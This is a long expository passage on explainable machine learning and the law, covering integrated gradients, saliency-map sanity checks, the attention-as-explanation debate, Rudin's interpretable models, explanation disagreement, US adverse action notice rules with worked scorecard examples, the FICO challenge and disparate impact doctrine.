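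Sundararajan and colleagues proposed *integrated gradients*, which start from a baseline input *x′* and collect the gradients along the straight line to the actual input *x*:

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) · ∫₀¹ [ ∂*f*(*x′* + *α*(*x* − *x′*)) / ∂*xᵢ* ] d*α*

In the example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the full score.

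The gradient correctly indicates that another month of residence would make no difference. The answer of 1 from integrated gradients depends on starting from zero years. With a baseline of one year, the method also gives 0, because the score is the same at one year as at two. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores close to zero and carries no signal, such as a black image, but an equivalent is harder to define for a loan applicant.

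Sundararajan, Taly and Yan justified integrated gradients with axioms, as Lundberg and Lee did for SHAP. If an input differs from the baseline in one feature and the model scores the two differently, that feature must receive some credit. Two networks that always give the same outputs must get the same attributions. The attributions must add up to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's. They turned to axioms because they had found no experiment that could tell a bad explanation from an accurate explanation of a bad model.

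Axioms didn't settle which method was right, however. For the function min(*x*₁, *x*₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to *x*₁, because it is the smaller value and so limits the score. Shapley values give each feature half. The but-for test gives each feature full credit, because setting either to zero brings the score to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues called the choice between the first two answers "somewhat subjective".

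"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" used its method, integrated gradients, to find a design fault in a chemistry network, where atoms with different neighbours were getting identical credit. But the paper acknowledged that it did not address how features interact or "the logic employed by the network". The GDPR uses almost the same words when it requires meaningful information about "the logic involved".

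### Testing the saliency maps

Two sets of experiments at Google Brain checked whether these methods responded to the right things. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, built two networks for recognising handwritten digits that differed only in how they encoded brightness. In the first, pixel values ran from 0 to 1, and in the second from −1 to 0. A constant added inside the second network cancelled the shift, since for a neuron with weights *w*, constant *b* and shift *m*,

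*w* · (*x* + *m*) + (*b* − *w* · *m*) = *w* · *x* + *b*

The two networks had the same weights and made the same prediction for every image, with 98.3% accuracy. Plain gradients gave identical maps for both. Multiplying the gradient by the input, a common way to sharpen the maps, gave different ones. Integrated gradients gave different maps when the baseline was all zeros and identical maps when it was a black image, but under a different kind of shift the maps differed with the black image too.

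Kindermans and colleagues treat the differences as failures. The zero baseline result can be read less harshly, since zero meant black in the first network and white in the second, and the method was therefore comparing the digit with two different reference images. The result is still awkward for anyone who wants to use attributions as reasons. Two offices could make the same decision about the same person and report different grounds because their programmers had stored the data differently.

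Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a model has learned. In the first test, they replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, from the output back to the input. In the second, they shuffled the labels in the training data, trained a new model to memorise the wrong labels with more than 95% accuracy, and compared its maps with those of a model trained on the correct labels. The model trained on shuffled labels had learned no real connection between images and labels, so it did no better than guessing on new images.

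| Method | What it computes | When the learned weights were replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Sensitivity of the score to each pixel | Map changed substantially |
| GradCAM | Coarse map from the last convolutional layer | Map changed |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient with negative signals removed on the way back | Almost no change |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Almost no change |
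| Integrated gradients; gradient × input | Gradients multiplied by the input or its distance from a baseline | Looked similar, but positive and negative signs were scrambled |

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of the network had been reset to random weights, because multiplying an image by random numbers gives a noisy version of the same image, in which a person can still see the bird. The maps that failed most clearly resembled the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no model. People found these maps convincing because they would have looked at an object's edges themselves.

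When the model was trained on shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. Adebayo and colleagues compare this to a medical case. If the explanation of a CT scan stays the same after the diagnoses are assigned at random, it never explained how the scan related to the diagnosis. In court, too, a map that stays the same after everything the model learned is destroyed wouldn't be evidence of why the model decided as it did, however sensible the map looks.

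Later work narrowed this finding without overturning it. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests and found that all the methods that leave the gradients unmodified responded to randomised weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the data and the task. On images made to contain two objects, only one of which determined the label, even guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test. A regulator therefore couldn't rely on a permanent list of approved methods.

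Passing the test is also weaker evidence than failing it. Adebayo and colleagues offered it as a way to rule methods out. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still applies it to an image classifier designed to be interpretable patch by patch. The maps changed a great deal when the weights were randomised, and the paper concludes that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". That conclusion is too strong, because the result shows only that the maps depend on the weights, and an inaccurate map could also depend on them.

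### The dispute over attention weights

Language researchers seemed to have an easier way to explain a model's output. Many of their models used *attention*, a component that gives each word in a text a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and combines the words in proportion to those weights. The model calculates the weights as it produces its output, so researchers didn't need to build a second model to estimate them. They often displayed the weights as a heatmap over the text and treated the words with the highest weights as the reason for the output.

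Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on about ten datasets, mostly with recurrent networks, which read a text word by word. They first compared the ranking of words by attention with a ranking by gradients and a ranking by how much the output changed when they removed each word in turn. The removal measure is close to a but-for test for words. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the average agreement on film reviews was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with word removal. For sorting messages about hockey and baseball, it was close to 0.1. Agreement with gradients was higher for much simpler models that just averaged the words, at about 0.65 on both datasets.

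Jain and Wallace then kept everything else in the model fixed and looked for very different attention weights that left the output almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste", which looks like a good reason for the verdict. The model gave effectively the same score with other weights that highlighted "was". They argued that the two words could not both be responsible. Diabetes diagnosis from hospital notes was an exception. A few telling words marked the positive cases, and changing the weights on those cases did change the output.

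Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's first experiment convincing but not their second. The model had learned its attention weights together with its other parts, but in the second experiment Jain and Wallace replaced those weights for one text at a time, without showing that any trained model would produce the new ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

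Their own tests gave more mixed results. They first forced the model to give every word equal weight. On two news datasets, its F1 score (which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, and has a maximum of 1) barely fell, in one case from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention contributed little there that needed explaining. On a diabetes dataset, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

Next they gave the learned weights to a simpler model that looked at each word in isolation. On diabetes, this model scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with its own learned weights and 0.753 with the original model's weights, so the original weights carried information about which words mattered. Finally, they trained whole models to match the original's predictions with different attention weights. The models could do this, but their weights could not differ from the original's as much as in Jain and Wallace's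 experiment. On three of four datasets, the new weights were also much less useful to the simpler model.

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation, which makes sense to people, or a faithful one. Anyone looking for the one true account of how a model linked words to its output should be cautious about attention. Faithfulness is the important test for legal purposes, because the Commerce Department's explanation of the census question was plausible too. But Wiegreffe and Pinter are right that more than one explanation can be true. A judge can have two sufficient grounds for a ruling and truthfully give either, although an appellant would want to know both.

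The dispute faded without being resolved. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asked why anyone who wanted faithful importance scores for words would use attention, when saliency methods exist for that purpose. This was reasonable advice, but saliency methods had problems of their own. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) looked only at tasks where attention agreed well with other importance measures, and still concluded from experiments with people that it didn't work as an explanation. However, they measured trust and reliance, and people can trust an unfaithful explanation. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) considered the debate unlikely to be resolved soon.

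### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thought it was a mistake to rely on explanations of black box models when the stakes are high. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018; journal version 2019), she argued that courts, hospitals and lenders should instead use models that people can understand directly.

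Rudin's central argument is that an explanation cannot be completely faithful to the model it explains. If it matched the model perfectly, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases. Even one that predicts every output can misdescribe how the model produced them. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race. A second model could imitate it well with the rule "predicted to be arrested because they are black", though the first never used race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it approximated COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in US bail and parole decisions, with a linear model that included race.

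She also denied that readable models are generally less accurate. Where the data consist of meaningful features, as in credit or criminal records, she reports that the difference is often negligible. Her example is a model that a program called CORELS found by searching for the rule list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + *λ* · (number of rules)

With *λ* = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule cuts errors by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, the resulting model predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The model's error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which takes more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of those inputs, more than half of all forms will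 contain an error.

Rudin noted that the GDPR requires at most an explanation and leaves unclear whether it must be accurate or complete. She considered two replacement rules. The stricter would ban black-box models for certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs as well. The weaker would require organisations that introduce black-box models to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Both avoid the translation problem, because the model's own rules would be open to inspection.

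Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong seems too strong. It holds for methods such as LIME, which replace the real model with a simpler one, but not for counterfactuals. If the lender's model would have approved the applicant with an income of £45,000, saying so is incomplete but entirely true. Her other objection, that explanations leave out too much, applies more widely. Her example is a photograph whose saliency maps look essentially the same for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute".

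Other researchers defended black-box models on practical grounds. Ribeiro and colleagues had already argued for explanation methods that work on any model, because many of the best classifiers were not interpretable and developers need to compare different kinds of model. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) likewise note that complex models are often more accurate. They also cite experiments in which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that supposedly interpretable models could make people worse at noticing and correcting a model's mistakes.

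Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more work and expertise to build, that companies can make money from secrecy, and that deep learning has large advantages for images. Her stricter rule also wouldn't apply to today's language models, since nobody has an equally accurate list of rules to replace them. Her argument is strong, though, for scoring borrowers or defendants. A defendant's lawyer can see that the Florida rule list treats young men as a separate category and can challenge that, even though the list doesn't justify it.

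### Disagreement and impossibility

Lenders and other companies mostly kept their complex models and added explanations. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies to find out what happened when the explanations conflicted. Of the 25, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist had seen a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards the denial under one method and against it under another.

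The researchers then ran six methods, including LIME, SHAP, gradients and integrated gradients, on the same models. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally worse on a German credit dataset with twenty features, and worse still on news text, where most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top eleven words in the same position. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both worked with large patches (a rank correlation of 0.90), but integrated gradients and a smoothed version of the gradient, compared pixel by pixel, were almost uncorrelated (0.001).

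Some of this disagreement is harmless in principle, because the methods measure different things. In the residence example the gradient is 0 and the integrated gradient is 1, and both are right. It becomes a problem when someone presents one of these numbers as *the* main factor. In an online study of how practitioners resolve such conflicts, 86% of their answers were either an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or that they didn't know. Researchers have also shown that an interested party can deliberately produce misleading explanations.

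One response was to train models so that the explanation methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives developers a way to adjust how much the methods disagree during training. This would spare a company the embarrassment of conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both fail to answer a court's question.

Extending the residence example shows why. In both SHAP and integrated gradients, the attributions must add up to the difference between the model's score for the input and its score for the baseline. With only one feature, that feature must receive the whole difference, however the model behaves between the baseline and the input. The table compares three models at *x* = 2, with a baseline of 0.

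| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 2 | Attribution to *x* | Effect of lowering *x* slightly from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises to 1 at *x* = 1, then stays flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | None |
| Rises steadily to 1 at *x* = 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Score falls |
| Rises to 2 at *x* = 1, then falls back to 1 at *x* = 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Score rises |

The attribution is the same in every row, so an applicant can't tell from it whether a slightly lower *x* would hurt her, help her or make no difference.

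In 2024 Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques, Pang Wei Koh and Been Kim, who had herself worked on both sets of saliency tests, published impossibility theorems that generalize the point. The theorems cover methods whose attributions add up in this way and also combine linearly across models, as those of SHAP and integrated gradients do. For model classes as flexible as neural networks, such methods can be no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves near a given case. The theorems don't show that these methods always fail, and they don't apply to someone who can query the model directly, for instance to run the but-for test.

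## 2018 to 2020: reasons for refusing credit become feature scores

US lenders had to explain credit refusals regardless of how the dispute over attribution methods turned out, because the law had required it since the 1970s. By the 1980s, an official commentary described how to find a lender's reasons by subtracting one set of numbers from another. Regulators had therefore already translated part of the legal concept of a reason into arithmetic before lenders began using machine learning.

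### The duty to state principal reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex or religion. It also requires a lender that refuses credit to send the applicant an *adverse action notice*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers Regulation B, which implements the Act. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, which includes the official commentary, gives the lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to send the notice. The notice must state specific reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. The reasons must include the *principal reasons*, meaning the main factors in the refusal. A lender can't just cite its internal policies or say that the applicant's score was too low.

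Congress added this duty in 1976, partly to educate borrowers. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, quote the legislative history, according to which refused applicants would learn, for example, that they had changed jobs too recently. Congress also wanted to discourage discrimination. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that this aim requires faithful reasons, because a lender that refused someone over a protected trait could otherwise give her a harmless-sounding reason.

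The commentary requires the reasons to describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal one. If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason for the refusal, the notice must include it, even if she can't see how it relates to repayment. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The rule doesn't require a specific number of reasons, although the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

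The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender that relied on a credit score to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of recent credit inquiries. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* explains that disclosing these factors doesn't satisfy ECOA. The factors explain only the score, and a lender might refuse someone with a good score because her income is low.

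### Three first reasons for one refusal

A traditional scorecard gives an applicant points for each factor and adds them up. Under the commentary, the lender can pick as principal reasons the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. The lender may also use any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either. Barocas and colleagues date the commentary to 1985, though the CFPB dates the two methods to 1982.

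An invented scorecard shows how much the choice matters:

score = 40 + 0.5 × income in $1,000s + 4 × years in job − 10 × missed payments

The pass mark is 70. An applicant with an income of $36,000, three years in her job and two missed payments scores 40 + 18 + 12 − 20 = 50. The average applicant has an income of $60,000, five years in the job and one missed payment. Applicants at the pass mark average $42,000, six years and 1.5 missed payments.

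| Factor | Her points | Average points, all applicants | Shortfall | Average points at the pass mark | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 18 | 30 | **12** | 21 | 3 |
| Years in job | 12 | 20 | 8 | 24 | **12** |
| Missed payments | −20 | −10 | 10 | −15 | 5 |
| Total score, including the fixed 40 | 50 | 80 | 30 | 70 | 20 |

Income ranks first among the reasons for refusing her credit when she is compared with all applicants, but last when she is compared with applicants at the pass mark, where years in the job ranks first.

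Both sets of shortfalls are Shapley values with the sign reversed. In a linear score a feature contributes the same amount whenever it is added, so averaging over the possible orders changes nothing. If *bₖ* is the weight on factor *k*, *xₖ* the applicant's value and *rₖ* the comparison group's average, and a missing factor takes that average, then

*φₖ* = *bₖ* · (*xₖ* − *rₖ*)

This gives 4 × (3 − 6) = −12 for years in the job, measured against the pass-mark group. The two official methods differ only in their baseline. A lender that applies Shapley values to a scorecard is therefore doing a calculation the commentary has allowed since the 1980s, and on this narrow point the translation into machine learning was exact.

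The counterfactual method gives a third answer. She needs 20 more points, and any one of three changes would supply them. The table shows the size of each change in median absolute deviations, the unit that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed. The values for the deviations are invented.

| Change that reaches 70 | Median absolute deviation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income up by $40,000 | $15,000 | 2.67 |
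| Five more years in the job | 2 years | 2.5 |
| Two fewer missed payments | 1 payment | **2** |

Missed payments are now the first reason. One deviation is worth 10 points for missed payments, 8 for years in the job and 7.5 for income, so no mixture of changes comes closer. The method would pick missed payments for every refused applicant who has enough of them to remove, whatever the rest of her record, because the answer depends more on the scorecard and the spread of the population than on her.

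Three reasonable methods produce three different first reasons from this scorecard, even though it is transparent enough for an applicant to do all the sums by hand. Rudin's remedy of using readable models doesn't settle which reason comes first, because the methods differ in what they compare the applicant with, and the model doesn't determine that. With three factors, a lender can list them all, and only the order changes. With dozens of inputs and room for four reasons, the choice of method can determine which factors the applicant is told about.

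### When factors no longer have their own points

The official methods need a separate number of points for each factor, and many machine learning models don't assign one. Suppose the lender deducts another 6 points from anyone who has both less than four years in the job and more than one missed payment. The scorecard no longer determines which factor those points belong to.

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) worked on this problem at the bank Wells Fargo in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. They pick a reference applicant whom the model would accept and change one factor from the refused applicant's value to the reference value. They measure the effect with the other factor at the refused applicant's value, then again with it at the reference value, and average the two results. If the reference applicant has six years in the job and one missed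 payment, changing either factor alone removes the whole penalty, so each factor gets 3 of the 6 points. With more factors, the same procedure becomes a version of the Shapley value that uses a single reference case as its baseline. They consider LIME unsuitable because a linear model fitted close to the refused applicant may be wrong for an accepted one.

This is a sensible extension of the official methods, but it lets the lender choose the reference point. According to Nair and colleagues, a common practice is to use someone with the best or nearly the best value on every factor. That matches neither of the groups in the commentary. Nair and colleagues think medians would be more reasonable, and they note that the applicant might prefer the counterfactual, the nearest point at which she would pass.

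A lender that follows the commentary and compares applicants with people who just passed still has to choose which of those people to use, and the choice can change which feature shows the largest shortfall. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes a simulated applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of her available revolving credit. Her largest shortfall came from the delinquency when she was compared with a broad sample of applicants who narrowly passed. With the same record and model, it came from revolving credit when she was compared with those whose delinquency histories were more like hers, and who used 27% of their credit on average.

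### Hidden assumptions

Barocas and colleagues call both principal reasons and counterfactuals "feature-highlighting explanations", since both pick out a few features and withhold the rest. Principal reasons are meant to identify what counted most against an applicant, while counterfactuals are meant to identify what she could most easily change. The difference matters in a law that exists to prevent discrimination, because a counterfactual can hide the fact that a decision depended mainly on something she can't change, and leave her believing that she could have controlled the result.

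They argue that such explanations are useful only under several assumptions that people rarely examine. One is that changing a feature corresponds to something a person can do. On the scorecard, another $40,000 of income would be enough to pass. But if the applicant gets it by moving to a new employer, her years in the job drop to zero and she scores only 58. If she stays and her pay rises by $2,000 a year, she gains five points a year and passes after four years, not five. She can't undo a missed payment and can only wait until the lender stops counting it.

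Which change counts as nearest also depends on the choice of units. If a lender's applicants had more varied incomes, with a median absolute deviation of $25,000, the $40,000 rise would measure 1.6 and become the nearest change. Barocas and colleagues would rather measure changes by how much money, effort or time the applicant would need, but that varies from person to person. They also raise the objection about units against principal reasons, where it seems mistaken, because the official methods compare points rather than raw values of income or years, and the scorecard's weights supply the common unit.

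An explanation also doesn't account for the rest of a person's life. Someone about to take a job with better health insurance is unlikely to turn it down to improve a credit application, and doing so might be unwise. If the notice mentions only income and debt, she may not know that changing jobs could count against her.

The remaining assumptions concern the model. The lender may retrain it before the applicant has acted on the advice. The model might also favour people with two to four years in a job over people with five or more, in which case an applicant whose notice lists "length of employment" can't tell whether her time in the job was too short or too long. Loans also come at different interest rates, so a lender that offers a counterfactual has to choose the rate the applicant would get by following it. Barocas and colleagues point out that the lender could choose the most profitable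 one.

Researchers have tried to build some of these concerns into the search. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) reviewed 39 papers on generating counterfactuals. Some methods rule out impossible changes, such as becoming younger. Others penalise changes to many features at once, keep the altered applicant similar to real people in the data, or account for causal links, such as an applicant getting older while earning a degree.

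Barocas and colleagues doubt that technical fixes can go far enough. To give good advice, a lender would need to know about an applicant's health, family and plans, and collecting this information would invade the applicant's privacy. Offering many alternatives, or a tool for trying out changes, would let applicants choose for themselves, but it could also reveal enough to reconstruct the model, which lenders want to avoid.

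These are strong objections to counterfactuals as advice. They are weaker against principal reasons, because ECOA entitles an applicant to know what counted against her but not how to get approved. The exception is the objection that a factor may count in an unexpected direction, which undermines even a bare list of factors.

### The FICO challenge

In April 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO announced an Explainable Machine Learning Challenge with several universities and the US Department of Defense to find out how well people could explain models of this kind (FICO, 2018). Jari Koister, a FICO vice president, said that without explanations, machine learning algorithms "cannot meet regulatory requirements, human scrutiny or customer expectations".

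The data covered 10,459 people who had applied for credit lines secured on their homes. Entrants used 23 features to predict who would fall more than 90 days behind within two years, according to *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020). FICO also required the predicted risk to move in only one direction as certain features increased. This constraint makes a short reason understandable, because an applicant told "missed payments" can safely assume that fewer would have been better.

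IBM won with a model of two rules with three conditions each. *AI Explainability 360* (2021), IBM's account, reports that the model was 72% accurate, against about 74% for the most accurate entry. That lends some support to Rudin's case for readable models, although a bank might care about roughly two more mistakes in every hundred applications.

The judging is less useful for learning what applicants need. FICO scored explanations by how useful they were to a data scientist who knew the field, and by how long that person took to read them. The data scientists saw the explanations without the model's predictions and had to guess what the model had predicted. Russell (2019), in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, objected that an entrant could do well on this test by supplying accurate predictions, even without a good explanation. He generated counterfactuals from the same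 data and found an application whose only problem was a missing external risk estimate. The applicant could act on that at once, but the competition did not test whether explanations helped applicants.

A team led from Duke University, including Rudin, also entered a readable model. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, grouped the 23 features into ten small scores, each with its own estimate of risk, and combined them. They found the model as accurate as the standard machine learning models they tried.

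They listed the main factors in a decision by taking the two small scores that contributed most and the two largest factors within each. Choosing reasons this way was awkward, even though the model was completely open, because the factors could overlap. For one applicant with a predicted default risk of 95.2%, the third factor was that her accounts were on average 48 months old or less, and the fourth was that they were 69 months old or less. The fourth follows from the third, so the list gave only three separate reasons.

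The team also produced rules that hold across many past cases. For example, the model predicted a high risk for all 700 people with a low external risk estimate and heavy use of their available credit. Such rules help show whether the lender treated similar people alike, which attributions leave open. With only attributions, a refused applicant may hear that she has too many open accounts even though someone with just as many got the loan.

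According to We Count's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*, the competition asked teams to build a complicated black box and explain it, but one team submitted a readable model instead. IBM's winning model was readable too, so the competition gave little support to the idea that credit scoring needs black boxes. Chen and colleagues suspected that FICO might still prefer a "secret sauce", and weren't sure they had met FICO's needs as well as its customers'. Commercial secrecy may therefore explain the continued use of black boxes better than any technical obstacle.

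### The consumer bureau's statement of July 2020

Lenders remained unsure which methods the law would accept. In *Innovation spotlight*, a blog post published on 7 July 2020 (date from Orrick's *CFPB seeking innovation in adverse action notices when using artificial intelligence*, 2020), the CFPB thought uncertainty about the rules might be slowing the adoption of AI in lending. It presented AI as a way to reach more borrowers. In 2015, it had estimated that 26 million Americans had no credit record and another 19 million had too little information for a widely used scoring model.

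The CFPB answered that the existing rules had "built-in flexibility". Lenders don't have to describe how or why a factor counted against someone, or how it relates to creditworthiness. They can also give reasons that don't appear on the official sample forms, as long as the reasons are accurate. The bureau suggested that this flexibility could help with models that rely on relationships people wouldn't expect.

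The exemption from stating "how or why" probably did little harm with scorecards, because most people can guess whether missed payments count for or against them. Applicants can't make that guess when a model relies on unexpected relationships, so the bureau was offering the exemption in the cases where it harms applicants most.

The post listed three open questions: how to determine principal reasons when the official examples dated from 1982, how accurate explanation methods are on complex models, and how to put the results into words consumers understand. It didn't approve Shapley values or any other method, but it invited companies to test new notices under programmes that could give them legal protection. The CFPB later added a warning that the post was "incomplete" and that lenders may not use technology for which they can't provide accurate reasons, a position it had set out in a 2022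 circular.

### What lenders gained and applicants lost

Lenders could now produce reasons automatically for a model of almost any complexity, without publishing the model. They still chose the method and comparison group, and the commentary doesn't require them to tell the applicant what they chose. A lender that wanted to avoid drawing attention to a factor might find an acceptable method that ranks it lower, and the notice would still be true. How often this happens is unknown. Barocas and colleagues weren't sure that lenders use the two official methods.

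Applicants still get a short list of factors, which is enough to alert someone whose file wrongly records a missed payment. But with a complex model, the list may rest on an estimate that she can't check, and she often can't tell in which direction a factor counted. The list also doesn't show whether a factor deserved its weight. Sudjianto and Burakov note that heavy use of credit can greatly lower an applicant's score while adding little information about default beyond what her payment history shows.

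Machine learning made these problems worse but didn't create most of them. The commentary that lets lenders choose between two baselines and omit "how or why" was written by regulators for scorecards. Barocas and colleagues propose that the law should at least require lenders to disclose how they generate their explanations. If the lender added one line telling the applicant with 50 points that it had compared her with people who just passed, she would know why her notice listed her years in the job first, and the lender would reveal almost nothing about the model.

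## 2016 to 2020: looking for intent in a model

An applicant can't tell from an adverse action notice that lists "years in the job" whether the lender refused her because of her race. Much of US discrimination law depends on what the decision-maker was trying to do, as does the law on fraud, market manipulation and most serious crimes. Between 2016 and 2020, researchers tried to work out what happens to these rules when a model makes the decision. In machine learning papers, they replaced discriminatory intent with a fact about the model's inputs. One lawyer argued that legal tests for intent would stop working, and two researchers wrote a mathematical definition of intention. In each case it matters whose intent they meant, because a model's builder and its user often work for different companies.

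### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment, or treating someone worse because of a protected trait, is sometimes obvious, as when an employer announces that no women may apply. More often the rule looks neutral, and a court has to work out why someone adopted it. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) paraphrases the Supreme Court's test for constitutional claims as whether someone chose the practice "because of, rather than in spite of" its adverse effects on a group. An employer who adopts a running requirement knowing that it will exclude most women, and regrets that effect, doesn't meet this test. In criminal law terms, the test requires purpose, not just knowledge.

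An employer can discriminate on purpose without being hostile, and the law still treats this as disparate treatment. A firm that prefers white salespeople only because its customers buy more from them is choosing by race. A firm that prefers male managers because women have tended to leave sooner is choosing by sex, even if its turnover figures are accurate.

In a disparate impact case, the claimant first shows that a neutral practice harms a protected group more than others. The employer can then defend the practice as a business necessity, and the claimant can answer that a less discriminatory practice would serve the business about as well. Some civil rights statutes allow these claims, but the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause doesn't. Some lawyers see the doctrine as a way to catch bad motives that nobody can prove, and others see it as a way to remove barriers that hold disadvantaged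 groups back, whatever the motive.

US regulators had already put a number on the first step. Kirat, Tambou and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, trace the *four-fifths rule* to Californian guidelines of 1972, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. The rule compares two selection rates:

impact ratio = share of the protected group selected / share of the other group selected

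If a company hires 50% of the men who apply and 20% of the women, the ratio of the women's hiring rate to the men's is 0.4. Agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination.

### Deleting a column

*On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (Xiang and Raji, 2019) found that machine learning papers often explained disparate treatment as the use of a protected trait in the decision, and disparate impact as a difference in outcomes between groups. Under those definitions, a builder could show there was no discriminatory intent by deleting the trait's column from the data, and could measure impact with a ratio of approval rates.

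Xiang and Raji object to the papers' versions of both disparate treatment and disparate impact. In a disparate treatment case, courts ask whether discriminatory intent motivated the person accused, and an algorithm can't have intent. Xiang and Raji even doubt that disparate treatment is relevant to the non-human parts of a system. In a disparate impact case, showing unequal outcomes is only the first step, and the papers left out whether the practice is justified and whether there are alternatives.

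The objection about treatment seems right in one direction only. A lender that gives its model applicants' race and lets the model lower some of their scores because of it has adopted a rule that treats people differently by race, and a court wouldn't need a theory of machine intent to see that. Including the trait can therefore be good evidence of disparate treatment, but leaving it out is much weaker evidence that there was none.

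Even a model's use of race can be misleading evidence of intent. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a college that predicts applicants' grades partly from teachers' letters. If teachers write weaker letters for Black students, only a model with access to race can learn that these students do better than their letters suggest, and correct for it. The papers' definition would count this as disparate treatment, but it is unclear how a court would see it. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion test because no Black firefighters would have been promoted, and the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment. Xiang and Raji report that some researchers took the case to mean that correcting a model's bias afterwards might be illegal. Other lawyers read it more narrowly, because the firefighters had spent time and money preparing for the test.

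Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, had already explained that deleting the column achieves little because legitimate criteria often carry the same information as the forbidden ones. They studied Title VII, the federal statute on employment discrimination, and found that discrimination by data mining is almost always a result of using the algorithm that its programmers did not intend. A review of the article on the legal site Jotwell describes a program that learned from past decisions by racist and sexist staff and reproduced their bias. Title VII offers no good way to decide who is to blame in such cases.

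Barocas and Selbst saw disparate impact as the best hope, though not a strong one, for people who were harmed but could not prove intent. An employer can defend a practice by showing that it predicts performance at work, and data mining finds whatever predicts the chosen outcome. An employer could therefore justify using a pattern that exists only because of earlier discrimination.

### A model that uses only postcodes

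Suppose a lender's model approves everyone in one postcode and no one in another. The first postcode is home to 80% of applicants in group A and 20% of those in group B. The model does not use group membership as an input.

The model approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.25. But the attribution to group membership is zero, because group membership is not an input to the model. If an auditor changes a refused applicant's recorded group but not her address, the decision stays the same, so her group also fails the but-for test.

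The zero itself depends on a choice of method. An auditor could include group membership in the Shapley calculation as a feature that the model ignores. If the calculation treats features as independent, group membership still gets zero. If it uses the real population, the answer changes. Let approval count as 1 and refusal as 0, and let the groups be the same size, so that the average score is 0.5. For a refused member of group B:

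| Order of adding features | Change from group | Change from postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Group, then postcode | 0.5 to 0.2, or −0.3 | 0.2 to 0, or −0.2 |
| Postcode, then group | None | 0.5 to 0, or −0.5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.15 | −0.35 |

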